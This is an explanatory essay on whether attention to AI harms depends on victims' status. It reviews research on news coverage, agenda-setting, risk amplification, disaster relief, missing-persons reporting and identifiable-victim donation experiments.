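# Whose harms get counted when AI risks are prioritized

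## How a harm comes to be counted

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can harm people in many ways, and nobody has the time or money to deal with all of them at once. Newsrooms, research funders, companies and governments therefore rank the harms, sometimes deliberately and sometimes just by attending to one and missing another. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which examines how coverage of AI risks varies by country and by politics, uses a classification that includes discrimination, toxic content, breaches of privacy, overreliance on AI and worse jobs. Researchers who study news, charity, medical research and public opinion have asked whether such rankings depend partly on who gets hurt, so that equally serious harms draw unequal attention, and the same question arises for AI.

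In a hypothetical country, a welfare office in the capital buys fraud-detection software that wrongly stops payments to 1,000 households for three months. A similar program in a poor rural district does the same to another 1,000 households. The debts and missed meals are about the same in both places. Within weeks, the case in the capital leads the evening news and a parliamentary committee questions the minister, but hardly anyone outside the rural district ever hears about the case there.

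Coverage alone doesn't show why the capital's case got more attention than the district's. Editors and ministers may care more about people in the capital. The letters from the capital's office may have mentioned the software, while in the district the money simply stopped and people blamed the local clerk. The national papers may have forty reporters in the capital and none in the district. Or the capital's case may have come first, so the district's was old news by the time it surfaced.

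### Status and visibility

Risk attention here means the coverage, concern, testing, money or rule-making that a risk receives. Social status means a group's standing in society, as shown by wealth, race, nationality, occupation or political influence. Visibility means how easily outsiders can learn that a harm happened, who suffered it and what caused it.

Harms to high-status people can have very low visibility. *From emergence to recoverability*, a 2026 article on risks from health information technology, describes how this happens in hospitals. Staff often cannot see whether a patient's data are incomplete or delayed, or whether a software patch has reached every part of the system, so they mistake early warning signs for local nuisances. Clinicians then invent workarounds, which keep care going but make it less likely that anyone reports the underlying fault. This can happen whoever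 the patients are, since a private clinic for executives could run the same software.

Harms to working-class communities can also attract national attention. Love Canal, a largely working-class neighborhood beside a buried chemical dump in Niagara Falls, New York, became one of the most heavily covered environmental stories in the United States in the late 1970s.

Still, low status often goes with low visibility, and can cause it. People without lawyers, spare time or a shared language with officials file fewer complaints, and outsiders often first learn of a harm through a complaint. Even an unprejudiced editor would then publish fewer stories about these people. Status would be a cause of the unequal coverage in that case, but criticizing the editor would do little to fix it, while better complaint systems might help.

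### Agenda-setting

Media coverage affects how risks are ranked because it changes how important the public and officials think an issue is, a process called agenda-setting. The communication researchers Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the term in a 1972 article about the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 registered but uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying. The answers closely matched the issues that newspapers, magazines and television had emphasized. McCombs and Shaw attributed this to readers taking a story's length and position as cues to how much the issue matters.

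Such a match does not show which way the influence runs. Editors may print what voters already care about, or both may be reacting to the same events. One hundred undecided voters in a university town are also a narrow base for a general theory. But hundreds of later studies took up the idea. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) traces its spread beyond the United States and its extension from the prominence of issues to that of their attributes, the features of an issue that news coverage emphasizes. For AI harms, the attributes may matter as much as the issue. A newspaper can run a dozen stories on face recognition that discuss error rates and never mention anyone the police arrested by mistake.

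The effect is weaker in people who have already made up their minds, and stronger in those who find an issue relevant but feel unsure about it. Communication researchers have studied how coverage affects public opinion far more than how public opinion affects government action, which would matter most to someone waiting for a wrong to be put right.

### The social amplification of risk

Agenda-setting research gives the news media the leading role. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) treats the media as one participant among many. It tries to explain why some risks that technical experts rate as minor cause strong public concern and large economic losses, while others that experts take seriously cause relatively little public concern. Its examples of the second kind are indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins, which are highly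 carcinogenic and found in peanut butter.

"The Social Amplification of Risk" borrows a model from communications theory. A hazardous event gives off signals, which pass through a series of "stations" that include the scientists who assess the risk, the agencies that manage it, news media, activist groups, opinion leaders and circles of friends. Each station processes only a fraction of the signals it receives, interprets them, attaches values to them and passes on a new message. The risk signal is amplified if it becomes stronger and attenuated if it becomes weaker. Amplification happens first as information travels and again as people respond to it, and their responses have further effects that spread outward like ripples.

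The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, shows how widely an accident's effects can spread. Kasperson and colleagues judged that the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone. Yet the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and reduced the operation of reactors worldwide. Attention can therefore change what regulators and companies do, though this example doesn't establish that it always does.

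A harm can be filtered out before journalists hear about it, and one left out of the first assessment is hard to add later. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency took a series of actions on ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on contaminated food and groundwater, which the public was intensely worried about, although it knew that leaded gasoline was also putting significant amounts of the chemical into the air. As a result, politicians, reporters and the public heard about the food and water from the start, but not about the air.

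The 1988 paper names four features of information that can raise concern: its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and its symbolic associations. It also describes an event's "signal value", the degree to which people take the event as a sign of something worse. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance because people understand trains, while a small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory may cause a great deal because it suggests that nobody has the technology under control.

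Signal value, which doesn't depend on who died, is a serious alternative to social status as an explanation of unequal attention. A single death that seems to reveal a new kind of danger from a chatbot could draw more coverage than a thousand wrong decisions by a benefits program, even if all the victims had similar social status. Some evidence suggests that features of the hazard matter. An analysis of 128 hazard events with nearly the same title as the 1988 paper, *Social amplification of risk*, found that social processes substantially shape an event's social and economic impacts, and that amplification varies systematically with the characteristics of the risk and the event. Attributing unequal attention to status therefore requires controlling for those characteristics first.

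Critics have complained for decades that no outcome could prove the framework wrong, because it can explain public alarm by saying that stations amplified the signal and public calm by saying that stations attenuated it. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, report this criticism and concede much of it. They call the approach a framework and not a theory, and say that it does not predict social outcomes, but they defend it as a way of organizing evidence and finding hypotheses to test. That seems about right, so the framework can suggest where to look for an overlooked harm but cannot show that anyone overlooked it because of who was hurt.

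The same review found that most studies since 2003 concern amplification, and fewer concern the attenuation that leaves risks neglected, although attenuation is thought to be just as common. One exception is a study of the US opioid crisis, in which the public response stayed muted while the warning signs grew in the years before 2011. The framework helped to describe this muted response, but it gave too little weight to economic incentives and offered no way to judge whether the response was appropriate.

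### Hidden hazards

In their 1991 essay "Hidden Hazards", Roger and Jeanne Kasperson, two of the framework's originators, argued that some hazards go unnoticed because they fall on people at the margins of a society or an economy, far from those who decide what counts as a problem. This argument comes closer than any other in this literature to the claim that victims' status determines how much attention a harm gets.

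Marginality was only one of the reasons they gave. Other hazards stay hidden because their effects are scattered across the globe, or because a society's own values lead it to overlook them. Kasperson and Kasperson (1996) argue in *The Social Amplification and Attenuation of Risk* that how institutions process a risk greatly shapes its effects on society. Hidden hazards don't affect only marginal people. Radon, a standard example of an under-noticed hazard since 1988, seeps from the ground into the houses of rich and poor alike. *Beyond Communication and Risk in a Post-Pandemic World*, a 2025 study built on a radon survey in Spain, still uses the social amplification framework to explain how risks can stay hidden or become visible.

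### Comparing like with like

Evidence of bias would be a severity-adjusted gap, which is the difference in attention that remains between two groups' harms after accounting for their number and seriousness. In the simplest version, a researcher adds up the harm each group suffered, weighting each case by its seriousness, and divides the attention each group received by that total. There is a gap if the two results differ.

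Raw counts of articles or grants don't show whose harms are neglected, because they aren't divided by how much harm each group suffered. Suppose newspapers print 300 articles about AI harms to one group and 100 about harms to another. If the first group suffered three times as much harm, coverage is proportional. If it suffered six times as much, it gets less coverage relative to its harm, despite having more articles. One dramatic lawsuit can also account for 200 of the 300 articles. Grant counts can mislead because a funder may pass over a serious problem when no one has proposed a promising way to study it.

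Counting news stories under risk headings like those in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* can show that privacy gets more coverage than discrimination, but not whether a breach of a rich person's privacy gets more coverage than an equally bad breach of a poor person's.

The hard part is measuring how serious a harm is. Deaths and lost wages are fairly easy to compare, but humiliation and loss of privacy are much harder. In 1988, Kasperson and colleagues went further and denied that there is any "true" risk for society to distort. But their puzzle depends on comparing public concern with expert estimates, and critics have long said that the framework implicitly treats the experts as correct. Anyone who measures a severity-adjusted gap also has to choose a measure of severity. The honest course is to state that choice and check whether the gap remains under a different one.

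### How small differences multiply

In this invented example, two groups, A and B, each suffer 1,000 equally serious harms from AI systems. Before the public sees a harm, someone has to recognize that it happened and that an AI system caused it, someone has to report it to an outside body, and a news outlet has to cover it. At each of these three stages, group B's harms get through at half the rate of group A's.

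| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harms suffered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recognized | 400 (40%) | 200 (20%) |
| Reported, out of those recognized | 200 (50%) | 50 (25%) |
| Covered, out of those reported | 40 (20%) | 5 (10%) |

The public sees 40 cases from group A and 5 from group B. The gap is eightfold because the twofold differences at each of the three stages multiply. Smaller differences also compound. If group B's rate were a tenth lower than group A's at each of seven stages, group B would end with about 48 percent as many visible cases.

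If the newsroom starts covering 20 percent of reported cases from both groups, group B's total rises from 5 to 10, compared with 40 for group A. An auditor who checked only the newsroom would find that it treats both groups equally, but the public would still see four times as many cases from group A as from group B.

A researcher makes a worse mistake by treating the covered cases as a record of the harms that occurred. In the original version, 40 of the 45 covered cases (89 percent) come from group A, so group B seems to have hardly any problem. If the researcher then checks for bias by dividing covered cases by recorded cases, the ratio is one for both groups. The check misses the gap in coverage because the record includes only cases that were covered.

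Real rates need not all favor the same group. If people in group B report only their worst cases, editors may find those unusually newsworthy and cover 40 percent of them, which would bring the total to 20. Coverage can also help people recognize harms, as when someone reads about a wrongful benefits decision and realizes the same thing happened to them.

The arithmetic doesn't show why group B's rates are lower. Its members might be poor, live far from a newsroom, or be harmed by systems that leave fewer traces. People who write about neglected harms often fail to distinguish the claims that attention is unequal, that the victims' status causes the inequality, and that the inequality changes what AI developers, funders and regulators do. A count with a sound denominator can support the first claim. To show that status is the cause, a researcher needs cases that differ in who was hurt and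 in little else, which usually come from an experiment or an accident of history. Unequal news coverage may not affect a regulator who works from complaint files, so the claim about decisions needs separate evidence, such as a rule or budget that changed after the coverage did and would not have changed otherwise.

People can notice or miss an AI harm at seven stages: news coverage, public sympathy, expert judgment, incident records (compiled mostly from news reports), research and testing, funding, and regulation.

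## Which victims the news covers and what coverage changes

In May 1999 a storm struck India, reportedly killing 278 people and affecting 40,000. On the same day a student shot and wounded six classmates at Heritage High School in suburban Atlanta. Because the Columbine school shooting had happened a month before, the US television networks covered Heritage at length and ignored the storm. The storm's victims got no relief from the US government. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, a storm of similar size had killed 250 people in India. The networks covered that one, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released American aid.

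Both storms hit the same country, so nationality can't explain why only one group got help. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) open *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* with this pair because they wanted to know whether coverage itself changes what a government does. Which victims get coverage is a separate and harder question, because groups that differ in status usually differ in other ways that interest editors.

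### How coverage affects disaster relief

The two economists studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. Their list came from EM-DAT, an international database that includes an event if it killed at least 10 people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help. The main US television networks covered about 10 percent of these disasters in their evening news. About 20 percent received relief from the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, generally the first US agency to reach a disaster.

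Disasters covered on the news were 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief than disasters that weren't. But severe disasters attract both coverage and aid, and officials who already plan to send aid may tip off reporters. Adjusting for the numbers killed and affected cut the difference to between 13 and 16 points. Even that probably overstates the effect of coverage, because the database omits some of what makes a disaster urgent, such as how badly off the survivors were.

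Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked for something unrelated to a disaster that affects its chance of coverage. They used the Olympic Games, because organizers set the dates years ahead and a half-hour broadcast full of Olympic stories has less room for a flood in Bangladesh. They also measured "news pressure", the minutes a typical broadcast gave to its top three segments, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. On October 3, 1995, when a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson, those segments together took up an average of 16 and a half minutes, and NBC covered nothing else.

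News coverage appears to affect which disasters receive relief. Disasters during the Olympics were about 5 percentage points less likely to appear on the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief, after adjusting for country, year, month and type of disaster. When the top three news segments ran an extra 2.4 minutes, the chance of coverage fell by about 4 points and the chance of relief by about 3. Disasters were no milder in busy news periods, at least in the numbers of people killed and affected.

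Dividing the fall in relief by the fall in coverage gives an estimate of coverage's effect on relief. Suppose busy news keeps 4 disasters in every 100 off the air, and 3 of those 4 lose their relief as a result. For those 4 disasters, coverage would have raised the chance of relief by 75 percentage points. Eisensee and Strömberg's version of this calculation, which combines the Olympics with news pressure and adjusts for severity, gives an effect of about 68 percentage points. This estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error is 25 points, so a conventional 95 percent interval runs from about 18 points to beyond the possible maximum of 100. Using the Olympics alone gives an estimate of 110 points, which is impossible for a change in probability.

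This large effect applies only to marginal disasters, which make the news only when little else is happening. The Indian Ocean earthquake of 2004 would have brought relief without any television coverage, and many small landslides would have brought none however much coverage they received. Eisensee and Strömberg put the effect for the average disaster at no more than about 16 points, so quoting only the larger figure overstates television's influence.

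The biggest doubt about the design is that the events filling the news might also distract officials. During an international crisis, an ambassador may have less time for a flood, regardless of what is on television. Several checks count against this. Leaving out the politically charged summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984 did not weaken the link between the Olympics and relief. Leaving out the third of each year with the highest news pressure left the estimated effect about the same, though much less precise. The second check is persuasive because it's hard to see why a slow news day would make an ambassador more willing to declare a disaster, unless it was because the disaster was more likely to get on television.

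The study doesn't establish why coverage matters. Viewers may lobby their representatives, politicians may want favorable publicity, or officials may treat a broadcast as a sign that the public cares. Agenda-setting could also explain the effect. The outcome also doesn't measure how much good the aid did. For most of the period, an ambassador's declaration initially released no more than $25,000, though further aid often followed.

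Deaths give another sense of the effect's size. In Eisensee and Strömberg's model, the probability of relief rises by 0.0442 for each unit of the natural logarithm of deaths and falls by 0.0078 for each minute of news pressure. News pressure ranged from 4.42 to 14.19 minutes. For two disasters at those extremes to have an equal chance of relief, the ratio of their deaths must be

exp(0.0078 × (14.19 − 4.42) / 0.0442) ≈ 5.6

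A disaster in the busiest period therefore needed nearly six times as many deaths as one in the quietest. By a similar calculation, a disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many as one on an ordinary day.

### Where the victims live

In the same data, the networks covered 18 percent of the disasters in Europe, 13 percent of those in Asia and only 4 percent of those in Africa. Part of the difference arises because Africa has many droughts and food shortages, which seldom make the news anywhere. But the gap between Europe and Africa was still about 21 percentage points after Eisensee and Strömberg adjusted for the type and date of each disaster and the numbers killed and affected.

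Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that an African disaster needed 45 times as many deaths as a European one to have the same chance of news coverage. This ratio appears in their conclusion and in later summaries such as Our World in Data's *Not all deaths are equal* (2017). The introduction to their manuscript gives a ratio of 40 to 1, but that compares Africa with Eastern Europe, so neither figure corrects the other.

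Both ratios sound more extreme than the gap in coverage behind them. Ten times as many deaths raised a disaster's chance of coverage by only about ten percentage points, so making up 21 points takes an enormous number of extra deaths. The ratios also depend on the shape of the line the economists fitted through thousands of disasters, and don't come from pairs of real disasters that got equal coverage.

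The gap in coverage probably affected relief, though the likely size of the effect depends on which estimate is used. If coverage raises the chance of relief by 16 percentage points, the estimate for the average disaster, a 21-point gap in coverage would lower that chance by about 3 points. If all the disasters that missed out on coverage were marginal, the drop would be closer to 15 points. For comparison, only about 20 percent of disasters received any relief.

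Disasters in South and Central America don't fit well with the idea that the continental gap ranks lives by status. The networks covered 18 percent of them, the same share as in Europe, and disasters there needed only about three times as many deaths for equal coverage. The region was much poorer than most of Europe, but it is also much closer to the United States and has more family and business connections to it. Tourism may matter too. NYU DRI's *Crazy academic research on disaster relief* (2010), a post from a development research institute at New York University, relays the finding that a country's popularity with American tourists heavily influences how much coverage its disasters get. Editors who expect viewers to care about places they have visited may be right, but their choices would still favor countries that attract tourists.

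More recent data partly contradict the old pattern. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events Such as Disasters* (2025) matched news articles to 470 disasters and terrorist attacks from 2020. It found no significant bias for or against Europe or Africa in US coverage of disasters, and deaths mattered more than any other factor. Coverage still rose with the size of the affected country's economy and its trade with the reporting country. A disaster in Nigeria needed ten times as many deaths as one in Russia to get the same attention in the US, and a terrorist attack needed 21 times as many. One year is a small sample, and 2020 was an unusual year for foreign news because of the pandemic and the US presidential election.

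In *Analyzing Geographic Bias of Newspaper Articles Reporting Global Climate Disasters*, Kong and Purves found that British newspapers' attention to climate disasters followed wealth more closely than it followed the disasters. The newspapers used specific place names almost only for Europe. These results fit the idea that victims' status matters. But rich countries also have more reporters, better phone networks and more trade, and a comparison between countries can't easily separate the effects of these factors from the effect of status.

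### The kind of hazard

The type of disaster affected US television coverage even more than the continent did. The table shows Eisensee and Strömberg's estimates for some of the types they studied. The last column is the number of deaths each type needs to have the same chance of coverage as one death from a volcano, with the country, date and number of people affected held equal.

| Type of disaster | Share covered by network news | Deaths needed to match one volcano death |
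|---|---:|---:|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

The figure for food shortages is uncertain because the sample contained only 38 of them. Moving that estimate by one standard error would change the ratio about fivefold. Still, the order makes sense, because a volcano erupts on a particular day and looks spectacular, while a famine worsens over months with no obvious moment to send a camera crew. Nationality and national wealth can't explain these differences, since the comparisons hold the country constant.

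Deaths also raised the chance of coverage much more than other suffering did. A tenfold increase in the number of people injured, homeless or otherwise affected raised the chance of relief by about ten percentage points but the chance of coverage by only three. Television news can therefore easily miss a flood that leaves a million people homeless but kills hardly anyone, even when relief officials take it seriously. Faulty benefits software that leaves thousands of families short of money for months is more like that flood than like a deadly earthquake, though evidence from natural disasters can't prove that editors treat it the same way.

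The preference for sudden disasters extends beyond American television. *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters* (Fetzer and Garg, 2025) examined 3,769 disasters since 2016 using about 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. It measured whether foreign outlets wrote more than usual about the affected country in the three days after each disaster. Coverage rose by an average of 7.4 percent after earthquakes, 2.9 percent after technological accidents such as transport crashes, 2.1 percent after wildfires and 1.3 percent after storms. The study found no consistent rise after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. Coverage also rose substantially once a disaster had killed more than about 20 people.

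Fetzer and Garg then tested how much of the variation in these rises they could predict. Connections between the two countries, such as trade, language and social ties, explained only about 0.5 percent alone. The disaster's type, duration and death toll explained about 12 percent. Together, the two sets explained about 19 percent, more than the two separate figures combined. Connections seem to matter mainly by changing how strongly outlets respond to deaths.

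One model predicts that German media would respond to a storm that killed 100 people in Bangladesh about as much as to one that killed 43 in Italy or 62 in Mexico. Indian media would respond to a storm that killed 45 people in Bangladesh about as much as to one that killed 100 in Italy or Mexico. A single worldwide ranking of nationalities would produce the same order in both countries, so these results look much more like a preference for people to whom the audience has some connection. They don't rule out a role for status, because outlets in a few rich countries reach readers around the world, and those outlets' local preferences could decide whose disasters become global news.

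These equivalences are predictions for hypothetical storms, from a model that leaves about four fifths of the variation unexplained. They also compare percentage rises in coverage rather than numbers of articles. German outlets presumably write more about Italy than about Bangladesh in an ordinary week, so the same percentage rise would mean more extra articles about Italy. The gap in the number of articles could therefore be wider than the death tolls suggest.

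Distance and language don't seem to explain the role of these connections, according to *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026), the University of Bonn's summary of the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Personal ties, which the economists measured partly through Facebook friendships between countries, and genetic similarity between populations mattered more. Fetzer takes genetic similarity as a sign of old migration, not as a cause in itself. Trade had only a weak effect in the 2025 preprint, which fits poorly with the correlation between trade and coverage of the 2020 disasters. Fetzer and Garg concede that personal ties may work by carrying information, which would make the harm more visible without making anyone care more about its victims. For example, someone with cousins in a flooded town hears about the flood sooner, and a reporter may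 too.

Within the United States, coverage of deaths also depends heavily on the type of hazard. Calvin Isch, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, searched 823,406 articles from major US news outlets for mentions of 14 causes of death between 1999 and 2020. Gardiner and Allan report in *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* that he found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, but 36 articles for every death from terrorism. Terrorism therefore got more than 11,000 times as much coverage per death as heart disease.

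Heart disease kills Americans of every class and race, so the low status of its victims probably doesn't explain the difference in coverage. The comparison also adjusts for severity only roughly, because it counts a death at 85 the same as a death at 25, and articles about foiled plots add to terrorism's coverage without adding deaths. Terrorism also threatens more than the people it has already killed, so some extra attention is reasonable, though perhaps not 11,000 times as much.

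Isch also looked at the remedies that articles mentioned. Articles on chronic diseases usually emphasized changes in individual behavior, while articles on sensational risks such as homicide and terrorism focused more on collective policy. Coverage may therefore affect how readers see a risk as well as how much they hear about it. They may come to think that patients are responsible for preventing heart attacks and the government for preventing bombings, but Isch's data don't show whether they do.

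### Diseases and missing people

Comparisons within one country remove differences in distance and foreign trade, so they are better for studying race. *Whose deaths matter?* (Armstrong, Carpenter and Hojnacki, 2006) compared US print and broadcast coverage of seven diseases over nineteen years. The number of people who suffer from a disease affected its coverage, but both kinds of media also gave much less coverage to diseases that disproportionately burden Black Americans relative to white Americans.

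Armstrong and colleagues compared seven diseases, not individual patients, and diseases can differ in many ways besides the race of the people who have them. One may be new or contagious, and another may have a famous patient. They also found that diseases tended to get more coverage when more organizations took an interest in them, though this depended on the kind of organization. Status may affect coverage partly through advocacy, because a group with money and political connections can set up an association and hire a press officer. If so, adjusting for advocacy would hide part of the effect of status. Much of what researchers had inferred about media attention from HIV/AIDS didn't hold for the other diseases, so it is risky to generalize from one famous case.

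Studies of missing people examine coverage of individual victims. In 2004 the journalist Gwen Ifill coined the phrase "missing white woman syndrome" for the heavy coverage of missing white women. Sommers (2016), in *Missing White Woman Syndrome*, compares two cases from 2013. Aaron Hubbard, a 17-year-old Black student, disappeared in Chicago after attackers threw him into a truck. A handful of short local stories covered the case, and police found his body eight days later. Hannah Anderson, a 16-year-old white girl from California, had disappeared three months earlier. CNN's website alone published more than 20 articles and 30 video segments about her in the week before the FBI found her alive. Sommers points out that police identified a suspect early in Anderson's case, which gave reporters a manhunt to follow, so the comparison doesn't prove that race caused the difference in coverage.

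To test the pattern more widely, Sommers collected every article about missing people published in 2013 on the websites of CNN and the main newspapers of Chicago, Atlanta and Minneapolis. He compared the people in the articles with the FBI's records of missing people. Black people and men made up a smaller share of the people covered than of the people missing, and those who were covered got fewer stories each. The two gaps multiply, as in the example of groups A and B.

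Sommers told NPR in Connecticut Public's *What We Know (And Don't Know) About 'Missing White Women Syndrome'* (2017) that white women and girls were the subject of about half of the articles, though they make up about a third of the US population. In the FBI's figures, missing people were roughly 60 percent white, 35 percent Black and 4 percent other. The FBI counted Latinos as white, which inflates the white share, so white people were probably even more overrepresented in the news than the comparison suggests. The FBI also didn't break the numbers down by race and sex together, so Sommers couldn't directly compare the coverage of Black women with the number who were missing.

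The comparison is weakest on severity. A teenager who leaves home after an argument and a child abducted by a stranger both count as missing, but editors have good reason to treat them differently. If the mix of cases differs between groups, comparing coverage with all missing people will make some of the resulting gap look like bias. Sommers acknowledges that the circumstances of an abduction might explain part of the gap. He could adjust for wealth only by using the local median income, and he had no measure of physical attractiveness, which some critics of the press think matters a great deal.

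A larger and more recent sample points the same way. Columbia Journalism Review's *How much coverage are you worth?* (2022) compares 3,600 articles from 2021 with NamUs, a US Justice Department database of missing people. It estimates that a young white woman missing in New York could expect 67 stories, while a Latino man of the same age could expect only 17 stories. The magazine made these estimates with an advertising agency for a campaign to change newsrooms, and its short account doesn't explain how they were calculated. NamUs is also incomplete. *Social Media, Newsworthiness, and Missing White Woman Syndrome* (Brandon, Emandache and Iwaniec, 2024) notes that a national crime database recorded 5,712 reports of missing Native American women and girls in 2016, but NamUs had only 116 of those cases. Comparing coverage with NamUs could therefore make a newspaper look fair even if it ignored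 nearly all of them.

Matching cases is a better way to isolate the effect of victims' status. Brandon and colleagues describe a Canadian study by the criminologist Kristen Gilchrist, who compared coverage of three Indigenous women and three white women who had gone missing and were found to have been murdered. She chose women whose lives gave the press little to disapprove of, so differences in reputation were unlikely to explain the results. The white women still got six times as much coverage. This is the strongest evidence here that victims' status affects coverage, but it covers only six women, and one unusual investigation could change the ratio a lot.

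The effect of this unequal coverage on missing people is less clear. Columbia Journalism Review states that coverage significantly influences whether they are found, but gives no figures. Sommers told NPR that little data supported the idea, though it seems intuitive. The evidence for an effect on legislation is also only suggestive. Brandon and colleagues cite a count of US laws named after crime victims between 1990 and 2016, in which 44 of 51 laws honored only white victims. Heavy coverage may have helped to pass those laws, but bereaved families with time, money and access to legislators could have secured both the coverage and the laws, and there is no equivalent of the Olympics here to separate the two explanations.

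### How coverage of police killings changed

Coverage of a group can also change quickly while its social status stays about the same. On August 9, 2014, a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, an unarmed Black 18-year-old, and large protests followed. *Whose Death Matters?* (Zuckerman, Matias and colleagues, 2019) examined news coverage of 333 other unarmed Black people who died at the hands of the police or in custody between January 2013 and June 2016. The researchers searched a large archive of online news for stories about each person from the two weeks after the death.

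For a 33-year-old man who died this way in a city of median size, the chance of at least one story about him rose from 39 percent before Brown's death to 64 percent afterward. The increase remained when the researchers left out four of the best-known later cases, so a few famous deaths don't explain it. An increase in killings is also an unlikely explanation, since the available counts suggest the number was fairly steady.

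The share of stories that mentioned another victim also rose, from about 2 percent before August 2014 to about 21 percent afterward. Reporters had started to treat each death as part of a pattern, which gave them a reason to cover the next one. In a small parallel from the disaster data, the networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered the same type on another continent within the previous three days, although Eisensee and Strömberg had expected that people might tire of disasters.

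The number of stories per death peaked about ten months after Brown's death and then fell. By mid-2016, it was statistically indistinguishable from its level in early 2013. Mentions of other victims also fell but stayed above their starting level, so reporters kept some of the change in how they covered deaths even after they were writing fewer stories.

Zuckerman and colleagues say their design can't show what caused these changes. They think the Black Lives Matter movement probably contributed, along with publishers, audiences and officials. Audience interest doesn't fully explain the decline in coverage, because Facebook users kept sharing the stories heavily after newsrooms began publishing fewer of them. But some of that later sharing may have come from readers hostile to the movement. Stories about the shooting of police officers in Dallas in July 2016 often mentioned two recent victims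 of police shootings, and these readers may have shared those stories.

The study also has no comparison group of white people who died in similar circumstances. If coverage of their deaths rose just as much after 2014, the racial gap in coverage stayed the same size.

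## Whether people help some victims less than others

The six murdered women in Gilchrist's comparison of Canadian news coverage were about as well matched as real cases can be, but they still differed in ways no researcher could remove. Experimenters avoid this problem by inventing the victims. Participants all read about the same flood or illness but are randomly assigned different victims, so any difference in giving between the groups comes from the victim or from luck. Some of these experiments vary how much donors know about the victim, which is part of visibility. Others vary the victim's nationality or race, which is closer to social status.

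### One girl or three million children

When a toddler known as "Baby Jessica" fell into a well in Texas in 1987, the public sent more than $700,000. Charities for starving children struggle to raise money for far greater needs. Psychologists explained such contrasts with the identifiable victim effect, a proposed tendency to help one specific person more than an anonymous group with the same need.

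*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) used real donations to test whether people give less to some victims than to others. Experimenters paid 121 people sitting alone in a university student center in Pennsylvania five one-dollar bills each to fill in a survey. Each person then read a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children, to relieve food shortages in Africa. One version gave statistics, such as the three million children affected in Malawi. The other showed a photograph of a little girl with a few lines about her. People gave an average of $1.17 after reading the statistics and $2.83 after reading about the girl.

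Those averages come from people who saw only the letter. The rest first read a short lesson about the effect, with Baby Jessica as the example. They gave $1.36 to the girl and $1.26 in response to the statistics, so the lesson nearly closed the gap, but only by reducing donations to the girl. In a later experiment with 159 people, printing the statistics next to her photograph also reduced donations, from $2.38 to $1.43.

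The letters about the girl and the statistics differ in more than identifiability. Only the girl's letter has a face, and five dollars may seem useful to one child but pointless against a famine. Small and colleagues describe an earlier field experiment that avoided most of these differences. Researchers asked people to help Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity, build a home for a family. Some people read that the charity had already chosen the family, and others read that it would choose later. Neither group learned anything else about the family. People gave more when the charity had already chosen.

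Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, varied the number of victims separately from the details given about them. They asked 247 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem how much they would give toward a drug costing 1.5 million shekels, then about $300,000. The drug would save one sick child in some versions and eight in others, for the same total price. Some students learned only that the children were sick, while others also learned their ages, their ages and names, or their ages and names with a photograph.

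To save a single child, the students offered an average of 47 shekels when they had no details and 84 when they had the child's age, name and photograph. For a group of eight children, the average stayed at about 44 however much the students were told. They therefore offered nearly twice as much for an identified child alone as for the same child in a group with seven others. They also offered no more to save eight anonymous children than to save one.

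These averages are very uncertain because each version had only about 30 readers, and their offers varied enormously. Students who knew only a single child's age offered an average of 26 shekels, less than others offered for a child they knew nothing about. No theory of identification predicts this, and it was probably chance. A further experiment, with 78 students and real donations, again found that one photographed child received about twice as much as eight. It included no anonymous children, so it tested the effect of number but not of identification.

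### What happened when others repeated the experiments

A 2016 meta-analysis took a weighted average of 41 experimental comparisons and found a correlation of r = .05 between identifying the victim and giving. The 95 percent interval ran from barely above zero to .10.

A correlation (r) of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Suppose a charity writes to 2,000 people, half of its letters describe an identified victim, and 1,000 people donate. If r is .05, about 525 of the donors received that letter and 475 received the other one. The extra 50 donors might be useful to a charity, but the difference is far too small to explain why one child in a well receives a fortune and thousands of others receive almost nothing.

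Even .05 may be too high, because journals have tended to publish experiments that find an effect and leave out those that don't. The 2016 meta-analysis checked for signs of this and found little cause for concern. Maier and colleagues later reanalyzed the same studies using robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which fits many statistical models to the published results. The models differ in whether they assume there is an effect and in what they assume about which results went unpublished. Models that account better for the published results get more weight in the final average.

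Maier and colleagues found moderate evidence of publication bias, and after correcting for it they estimated an r of .002. In the charity example, that would be 501 donors against 499. The published results were about 15 times as probable under the models with no effect as under the models with an effect.

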